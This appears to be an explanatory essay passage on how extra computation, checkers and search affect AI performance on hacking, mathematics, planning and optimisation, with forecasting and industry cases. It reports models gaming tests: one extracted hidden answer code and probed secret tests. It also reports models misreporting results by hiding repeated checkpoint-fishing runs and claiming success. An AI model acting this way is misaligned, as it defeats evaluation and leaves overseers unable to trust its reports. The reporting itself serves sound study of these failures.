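The returns look better when measured by the length of task a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularised this measure, called the "time horizon". A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. A twentyfold increase in tokens therefore lengthened the horizon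 about sevenfold, and the tokens needed per hour of human work rose about threefold.

The same results can show sharply or mildly diminishing returns, depending on the measure of performance. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours, and so on. Each doubling of a model's time horizon then adds the same number of solved tasks. Returns therefore diminish sharply when measured by the number of tasks solved, but much more mildly when measured by the size of the largest project the model can finish.

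Across hacking and software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. AISI estimates that tokens grow as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times longer would need five to ten times as many. Its round figures rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Either way, a fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

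Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. AISI measured a year's progress and found a trend about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks. The newest model in these tests dates from April 2026, so the results don't cover the models that produced the mathematics of that autumn.

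Better use of tokens can help a model more than extra tokens. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. The official test program deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped old actions from its record. When experimenters kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and its output fell to a sixth of its previous length.

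### What a straight line costs

When accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, each equal gain takes more computation than the last. On o1's chart, a hundredfold increase in computation added 60 percentage points, so each tenfold increase added about 30. At that rate, if 20 percent accuracy costs $1 per question, 50 percent costs $10 and 80 percent costs $100.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at each level of spending. METR's usual horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost comparable to a wage. For people, this hourly cost hardly changes with task length, because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job.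 The chart puts a software engineer at about $120 an hour.

For models, the hourly cost falls at first and then rises. Ord calls the cheapest point the model's sweet spot. It was 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond it, costs climbed steeply:

| Model | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
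| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | about $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | about $525 |

GPT-5 therefore cost about 25 times as much to run on a task less than three times as long, and it would still fail half the time. Ord concludes there is moderate evidence that even the hourly cost of the best performance is rising exponentially. If so, agents will be able to do long tasks some time before it makes economic sense to use them for those tasks.

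These figures are probably too high. Ord warns that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the older, more expensive o1. He also counts the full spending limit as the cost of every task. That limit has to cover the most expensive successes, which tend to be on tasks much longer than the horizon, but a typical successful run stops well before reaching it.

Costs also fall quickly after a model comes out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems. In December a newer model needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only to about a third. Smaller models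 had learned to imitate larger ones, chips had improved, and models had learned to reason more concisely. If costs fell tenfold a year, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later.

An exponential fall in price offsets a logarithmic return. If the same sum buys five to ten times as much every year, the effect is equivalent to doubling the budget 2.3 to 3.3 times a year. Where each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, a user sees steady progress without spending more. Epoch AI cautions that the fall in price might slow, because models below a certain size may never make good agents. It also cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on benchmarks than on real work.

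More training might also reduce the need for long reasoning, but Ord argues that this is a poor substitute. On o1's charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning improved performance about half as much as a hundredfold increase in thinking, so matching the full gain would take 10,000 times more training. Epoch AI thinks the evidence for this figure is thin. The figure comes from a few points on unlabelled charts, and in a later study of reinforcement learning, a better training method more than doubled the slope.

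### Finding a right answer and recognising it

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 percent, a hundred attempts include a right answer 63 percent of the time, and a thousand almost always do. A user who needs one answer still has to identify a right one among the attempts.

Voting won't help if the model gives the same wrong answer 5 percent of the time and the right answer less often, because with enough samples the wrong answer will almost certainly get more votes than the right one. A checker can help, but even a small error rate limits it. If the checker accepts every right answer and a small share of wrong ones, and the user picks at random among the accepted answers, some picks will be wrong no matter how many samples the model draws.

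| Attempts | At least one is right | User picks a right one, if the checker accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers | User picks a right one, if it accepts 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 99% |

With the weaker checker, more attempts can't raise the user's chance of getting a right answer much above 50 percent. Wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so about half of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. Harder problems need a more reliable checker because right answers are rarer.

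A model's attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, since it tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's 48 hardest problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. If each run had been equally likely to solve any of the problems, the two together would have solved about 11.

A better model helped more than repeated attempts did. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of these problems in a single run, while all models in all earlier recorded attempts had solved 13 between them. The exact scores should be treated with some caution because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

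A capable model may also learn to satisfy the checker without solving the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. More computation gives a model more chances to find such loopholes, so a rising score may partly reflect flaws in the test.

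### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling. One question describes a person who has an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant statement about probabilities, and asks how many fruits the person has. With more reasoning, Anthropic's Claude models were more likely to use the irrelevant numbers in their answers. OpenAI's models were less affected by such distractions, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply the puzzle's solution by mistake.

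In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, and models that answered quickly mostly relied on them. When they reasoned longer, some models gave more weight to plausible but less informative facts, such as hours of sleep. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this error. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose such failures, so the results don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

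The evidence on newer models is less direct. McFadyen and colleagues limited their 2025 and 2026 models to 16,000 reasoning tokens per step, the length at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. This suggests that a single stretch of thought can still be too long. Their runs with feedback could not reveal a decline over a whole attempt, because each run ended as soon as the model submitted a right answer. Without feedback, a model may find the right answer, keep thinking and then abandon it.

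### Proof search in mathematics

Lean checks formal mathematical proofs almost perfectly, so a model can search for as long as its compute budget allows without mistaking a wrong proof for a right one. A person still has to make sure that the Lean statement is the intended theorem. Without such a program, checking is slow. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company believed that at least five of the ten were right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

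On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with unusually good information about the search behind them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9 percent. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372, which is about 6 percent of those it tried, and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

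The search used little computation per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not use the teams of 10,000 agents it had used before.

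OpenAI's average covers only the problems where the model got a result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, the search cost about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still very little for problems that had been open for years or decades. OpenAI had published ten similar results in the summer, for under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't disclose how many failures it had paid for.

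These figures count against one use of the intractability argument. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is an NP problem, and a complexity theorist would expect the worst cases to be hopeless. But a few hours of search solved several hundred problems that people had long failed to solve, so their failure did not show that these problems were among the worst cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes an example in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). In October an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, whose possible existence had troubled number theorists for decades, do not exist. The proof took eight pages, and mathematicians soon shortened it to five.

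We can infer little from the same figures about what further search would achieve. OpenAI published the average amount of computation used, but not how the share of problems solved changed with computation, so we can't tell whether ten times as much would have solved 10 percent of the problems or 30. Some of the remaining problems may be far harder. The 凤凰网 article also reports Aaronson's remark that OpenAI and Anthropic were both using their best internal models on P versus NP, without success by early November.

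In some successes, a person worked with the model instead of leaving it to search alone. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. A mathematician who suggests approaches and drops unpromising ones might save a great deal of searching.

### Inventing a training method

Extensive experiments helped much less in a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models. The standard was SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, worth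 thousands of dollars, to run its own experiments.

By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the method's slower training and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

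Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is the best-of-N model in the case where no run is truly better than another. Among ten such runs with normally distributed noise, the best will on average look 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

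A lack of ideas was only one obstacle. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the original result even though they had apparently memorised details of SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

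Feedback partly explains the difference from mathematics. Lean can check a proof with little computation and no noise, whereas a training experiment takes hours of computation and returns a score that varies by chance. So a model can test far fewer ideas, and each test provides less information. This probably applies to much planning outside mathematics, where trying out a plan is slow and the result depends partly on luck.

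However, Epoch AI's test covers only one invention and uses a published success as its standard, which leaves out the ideas that human researchers tried and dropped. If OpenAI had given its model only one of the 4,000 mathematics problems, the model would most likely have failed too.

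## Tests of language models on planning problems of growing size

To find where a model's ability runs out, other researchers make one kind of problem steadily larger and record the size at which models stop solving it. This is close to a direct test of the intractability argument, which predicts that a much better model will handle only slightly larger instances. But only failures caused by hard search support that argument, and a model can also fail on a large instance because the answer is long or because it makes a slip.

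### Long answers, hard searches and slips

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks of different sizes from one peg to another, with a third peg to use along the way. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and over a million for 20, but the player doesn't have to search for it. Every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place.

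Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world, or Blocksworld, is NP-hard. Suppose block A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A can't move onto D until C is moved, and C can't move onto B until A is moved, so one of them has to go on the table first. In a large task many such deadlocks overlap, and putting one well-chosen block on the table may break several of them. The problem is NP-hard because the shortest plan requires choosing the fewest blocks that break every deadlock.

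In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, then moved disk 5 onto the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps and reported that it had finished. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to study such errors in which experimenters give the model the best strategy and ask for each move and the resulting position. The answers show whether the model chose a wrong move or got the position wrong.

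Occasional errors alone can make accuracy collapse as a puzzle grows. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9 percent of the time, it solves the puzzle with seven disks in 88 percent of attempts, with ten disks in 36 percent and with twelve in 2 percent. If it made a tenth as many errors, it could complete sequences ten times as long, but that would add only about three disks. A chart of disks solved would then suggest sharply diminishing returns despite the tenfold increase in sequence length.

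### Blocksworld in disguise

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University created *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models can plan. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words, so the tasks are logically the same but no longer look like stacking blocks.

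Language models did badly on these tasks for two years. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best conventional language model solved 62.6 percent of the plain tasks, and that none reached 5 percent on the disguised ones. The preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 97.8 percent of the plain tasks and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, but it solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger plain tasks with 6 to 20 blocks. Fast Downward, a classical planner (a program that searches for plans without using a language model), solved all 600 tasks in both versions in about a quarter of a second each.

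Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so intractability can't explain the failures on the disguised tasks, which show that models relied on familiar wording. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in GPT-4.1, which solved 92 percent of a set of plain tasks but 18 percent of the disguised versions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did well on both, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised task.

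More recent models still differ widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97 percent of Mystery Blocksworld tasks and GPT-5.4 only 33 percent. Another language model graded the answers, and repeating the grading changed some scores by up to 12 points, far too little to explain the difference.

### The Illusion of Thinking

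The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles of increasing size:

- **Tower of Hanoi.**
- **Checker Jumping.** The player swaps n red and n blue checkers on a single row by sliding them or jumping over the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
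- **Blocks World.**

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. This happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (255 moves), four checkers of each colour in checker jumping (24 moves) and three actor-agent pairs in river crossing (11 moves), and by 30 blocks in Blocks World. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but they wrote less as they neared the size at which they failed, even though most were well below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini.

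Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of current models can scale only up to a fundamental limit, but their puzzles are not evidence of a limit based on computational hardness. In River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs, the six people and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives at most 128 situations. A simple program could check them all instantly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

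*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised two objections to the scoring. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the experiment counted these cases as failures. In Tower of Hanoi, at about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for full solutions with at most 12 or 13 disks. Some models also stopped early on purpose. One output read, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

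The revised Apple paper leaves out the impossible crossings and all towers of more than 12 disks, but the collapse remains because it happens at smaller sizes. With ten disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 100 of 1,023, long before they reached their output limit. Lawsen's objections therefore explain the results for the largest puzzles, but slips better explain most of the others. Telling models how to solve the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which also suggests that they had trouble carrying out the solution. The same test on Checker Jumping is less informative because the method supplied was a trial-and-error search through the legal moves.

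Later models did better. La Malfa and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on Tower of Hanoi puzzles of various sizes, and it solved 73 percent of them without help.

### Language models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), first posted as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, is the largest comparison of language models with classical planners. It uses 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core, and the models had no tools. A separate program checked every plan. In the disguised version of the tasks, random strings replaced every name.

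| Program | Tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

The models did best in domains with repetitive plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete.

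Any valid plan counted as a solution, however long. In Blocksworld, the Gemini models often used the simple method of putting every block on the table first, which requires keeping careful track of the blocks but almost no search. The progress since GPT-3.5 is therefore little evidence about whether models can overcome computational hardness. It does show that the problem size at which current models fail is a poor guide to what later models can do. The models Apple tested were failing by the time problems reached 30 blocks, and within a year other models were solving some tasks with hundreds of blocks, although the tasks were not identical.

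The planners remain far cheaper. They often finish within seconds on one core, while the language models use orders of magnitude more energy.

### Shortest plans and best routes

Tests that require the best plan are more relevant to intractability, but only if the instances are hard. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3 Pro for Blocksworld plans. According to the abstract, models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", but the appendix shows that Gemini found valid plans for only 43 of the 124 tasks in the three main sets, and 38 of those plans were as short as possible. LAMA solved 14 tasks, but it had only 60 seconds for each, compared with 30 minutes in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

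These tasks also avoid the hard part of the problem, resolving deadlocks, because no two of the blocks that had to form the new tower started in the same tower. A planner can clear each block in turn and stack it, and a short formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Gemini's reasoning grew in proportion to that length, at about 47 tokens per step, as we'd expect from a model following a fixed procedure. When Bohnet and colleagues put two of the required blocks in each tower, Gemini solved 18 of 50 tasks, and only five of those plans were as short as possible. Most of the others were about 25 to 35 percent too long.

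*ConstraintBench* (2026) tests models on business optimization problems without giving them a solver, and compares their answers with the optimum found by the solver Gurobi. On vehicle routing, GPT-5.2 satisfied every constraint in 80 percent of tasks but never found the best routes. On shift scheduling, the typical valid answer from the models tested was optimal. The benchmark can only include problems that a solver has already solved, so failures show that a model searches less well than a solver, not that the problems are intractable.

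Models also make simple mistakes on small routing problems. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models struggled to give valid routes beyond 15 to 20 cities and often left cities out or visited them twice, even though listing each city once requires no search.

Searching in words also takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), leading models switch to simple greedy rules when a travelling salesman problem grows from five cities to eight. Eight cities allow only 2,520 round trips, but a model would need tens of thousands of tokens to write them all out. Exponential growth will therefore become a problem for a model that searches this way at much smaller sizes than for an ordinary program.

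### Letting the model write code or call a solver

Much of this changes if the model can write a program instead of listing every move. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The computer that runs the program generates the moves and keeps track of the disks.

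Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning, much as a mathematics exam may ban software that does integration. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the intractability argument concerns what an AI system can achieve, and such a system could use any available software.

A solver can do a hard search far more efficiently than a model writing in words, though the search remains hard. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate problems into rules for a solver called clingo. To find the shortest Blocksworld plan, clingo looks for a plan of one step, then two, then three, and so on, so the first plan it finds must be the shortest.

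The benefit of using a classical planner depends on the model and the task. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, the planner raised GPT-5.4's success on Mystery Blocksworld from 33 to 100 percent, while Gemini-3-flash had little room to improve. On hard Sokoban puzzles, the planner lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's success from 78 to 20 percent.

A solver may not help if the model describes the problem incorrectly. If the description omits a weight limit, for example, the solver can return a plan that overloads the van. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2's descriptions let the solver find a solution 91.1 percent of the time, but only 0.5 percent of the descriptions were correct. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1 and 22.6 percent.

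The most direct test of how hardness affects performance compares NP-complete problems with similar easy ones. For example, colouring a network with three colours is NP-complete, but with two colours it is easy, because colouring one node determines the colours of its neighbours. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs for 12 such pairs, after other models had reworded the problems to hide their textbook form. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4 percent of the NP-complete problems and 94.4 percent of the easy ones. The 12 models averaged 35.4 and 63.8 percent.

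On the NP-complete problems, only 23 percent of failed test cases were timeouts, so the result is weaker evidence for intractability than it appears. Another 44 percent were crashes and 33 percent were wrong answers. Nearly half of the crashes in the study came from malformed or incomplete code. Some wrong answers may still reflect hardness indirectly, because models sometimes used a quick heuristic where the problem required an exact method.

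Sayeedi and colleagues also point out that making the time limit ten times as long raised average success on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5 to 31.9 percent. This is weaker evidence that slowness wasn't the problem, because many exponential-time programs would have run out of time under either limit.

A problem's wording affected the models' success rate about as much as its computational hardness did. Models solved 61 percent of the NP-complete problems in their original wording, but only 56 percent of the easy problems when the wording disguised them most heavily.

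Some problems are too large even for a good solver. *FrontierOR* (2026) collects optimization tasks from research journals, with up to 100 million variables. On the large instances, 48 percent of the reference runs took longer than the one-hour limit, so a model has to design an algorithm that exploits the structure of the problem. Current models still struggle to do this, but they did considerably better on the hardest tasks when they could revise their algorithms repeatedly.

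## What more computation and better plans have been worth in forecasting and industry

Even if a more intelligent system finds only slightly better plans, the improvement may be worth a lot. The fourth step of the intractability argument, as Gwern reconstructs it, is that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and the fifth is that slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. Records from forecasting and industry provide a test of these steps, although most of the figures come from the organisations that made the improvements.

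### Five fields over several decades

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the average gain from ten times more computing power. The line accounts for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the field. They conclude that computing power has mattered at least as much as everything else combined in most of these fields.

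The last two columns of the table show a stricter test, which compares each change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing | Variation explained | Gain in the stricter test | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 88% | 93 Elo | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo | 49% | 209 Elo | 24% |
| Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 0.21°F smaller | 37% |
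| Protein folding, scored from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points | 95% |
| BP's success rate in offshore exploration | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points | 18% |

Each equal gain therefore took about ten times as much computing as the last. Weather forecasting shows the same pattern even though it isn't hard in the complexity theorist's sense, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a problem is intractable. Doubling a forecast's resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much computation, so the work grows only polynomially. Returns diminish partly because small errors in the measured starting conditions grow as the forecast runs, which a faster computer can't prevent.

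The percentages also don't show how much of the progress computing caused, because programmers found better algorithms over the same decades and forecasters began using satellites. In the weather data, the calendar year alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so anything else that improved steadily would fit the record of forecast accuracy almost as well.

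Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, citing engineers' direct tests of it. The US weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such tests show that computing helps, but not how much of the historical gain it would have produced without better methods. The stricter test reduces the estimated gain in four of the five fields, most of all in chess. It may underestimate the gain, because programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware.

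The protein estimate rests on only five data points, since almost none of about 200 papers reported how much computation they used. Thompson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Rosetta@home, a project that runs folding software on tens of thousands of computers, varied the amount of computation but kept the method the same. Their text says ten times more computation produced a gain of 3 to 8 percent, but their regression table shows only 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. For the hardest proteins, the kind used in the main analysis, the table shows a gain of 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 in the historical data. If the table is right, most of the historical gain came from better methods, such as AlphaFold, that also used more computation.

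The oil estimate is fragile too. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that growth would have added about 230 points to a drilling success rate that can't exceed 100%. The estimate makes sense only when combined with a second estimate, that the success rate would otherwise have fallen by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out.

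Thompson and colleagues cite a success rate of 70 percent for wells chosen with three-dimensional seismic models and 30 to 35 percent for wells chosen without them. The models need far more computation than older methods, but at those rates a company using them would drill about 1.4 wells for each productive one instead of about three. At $4.9 million to $8.3 million per onshore well, that saves roughly $8 million to $14 million per productive well, before subtracting the cost of the survey.

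### Weather models that learn

Traditional, physics-based weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using one in its daily service in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the learned model beat the best physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

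In July 2025 the centre added a learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. According to ECMWF (2025), it runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble, again uses about a thousandth of the energy, and predicts surface temperature better. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, cutting computing power to a thousandth should have made a three-day temperature forecast about one degree Fahrenheit worse. Their estimate describes how much computing improved forecasts with the methods of its time, and a new method can change that relationship.

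Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid, with points 31 kilometres apart instead of 9. If doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computation, the coarser grid alone would cut the work about 40-fold. The energy figure covers making a forecast but not training the model. The learned ensemble also gets its starting conditions from a physics-based system, so it couldn't replace the older approach entirely. ECMWF's newsletter reports improvements of up to 25 percent, but also worse forecasts higher in the atmosphere, such as those of temperature where air pressure is about a tenth of that at the ground.

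All these comparisons come from ECMWF itself, but it publishes the full set of products from its single learned forecast, so outsiders can compare those products with the weather that follows.

### A scheduling rule at Google

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. Language models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions are changed further.

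One of its first uses was in Google's data centres, where a scheduler called Borg assigns incoming jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are free, those cores are stranded because no more jobs fit. Avoiding this is a version of bin packing, the NP-hard problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, Borg picks the machine with the lowest value of

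c + m + m/c + c/m

The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the total tends to be lower on machines where the job would take similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the total is 3. On a machine with 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.1 and 0.8 and the total is about 9. Borg would choose the first machine because its total is lower. On the second, the job would leave 18 cores free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

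According to the *AlphaEvolve* paper, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. Google first tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then measured the effect across all its data centres. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that the rule had by then been in use for over a year. Google supplied all these figures, and outsiders can't easily check them.

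AlphaEvolve searched once, to find the formula. Applying the formula takes only a few arithmetic operations, so Google gained the 0.7 percent without searching longer for each job's best machine. The gain is proportionally small, but for a company with a million machines it would equal 7,000 extra ones.

A simpler version of the problem leaves little room for improvement. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes an open system similar to AlphaEvolve that evolved a rule for packing items that arrive one at a time. With about 200 calls to a language model, it reduced the number of surplus bins from 0.68 to 0.55 percent of the optimum on one standard test. Even a superintelligence could save no more than the remaining 0.55 percent, and probably less, because the optimum is for a packer who knows in advance which items will come.

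Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses, some with much larger improvements. A neural network for planning power flows in electricity grids now finds workable solutions in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. Google's Spanner database writes 20 percent less data to storage for each request. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 percent, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres a year, so the saving was fairly small in absolute terms. Google and its customers supplied these figures too, and the list contains only successes.

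### Delivery routes at UPS

The American delivery company UPS has published more detail about what better plans cost and saved. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), Holland, Levis and colleagues, who all worked for UPS, describe ORION, a program that chooses the order in which each of 55,000 US drivers makes their stops, typically 140 to 160 a day. The task is a travelling salesman problem in which some customers must receive their packages within set hours. The exact method they tested was too slow, because drivers leave as soon as their vans are loaded and a wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. ORION therefore uses fast heuristics.

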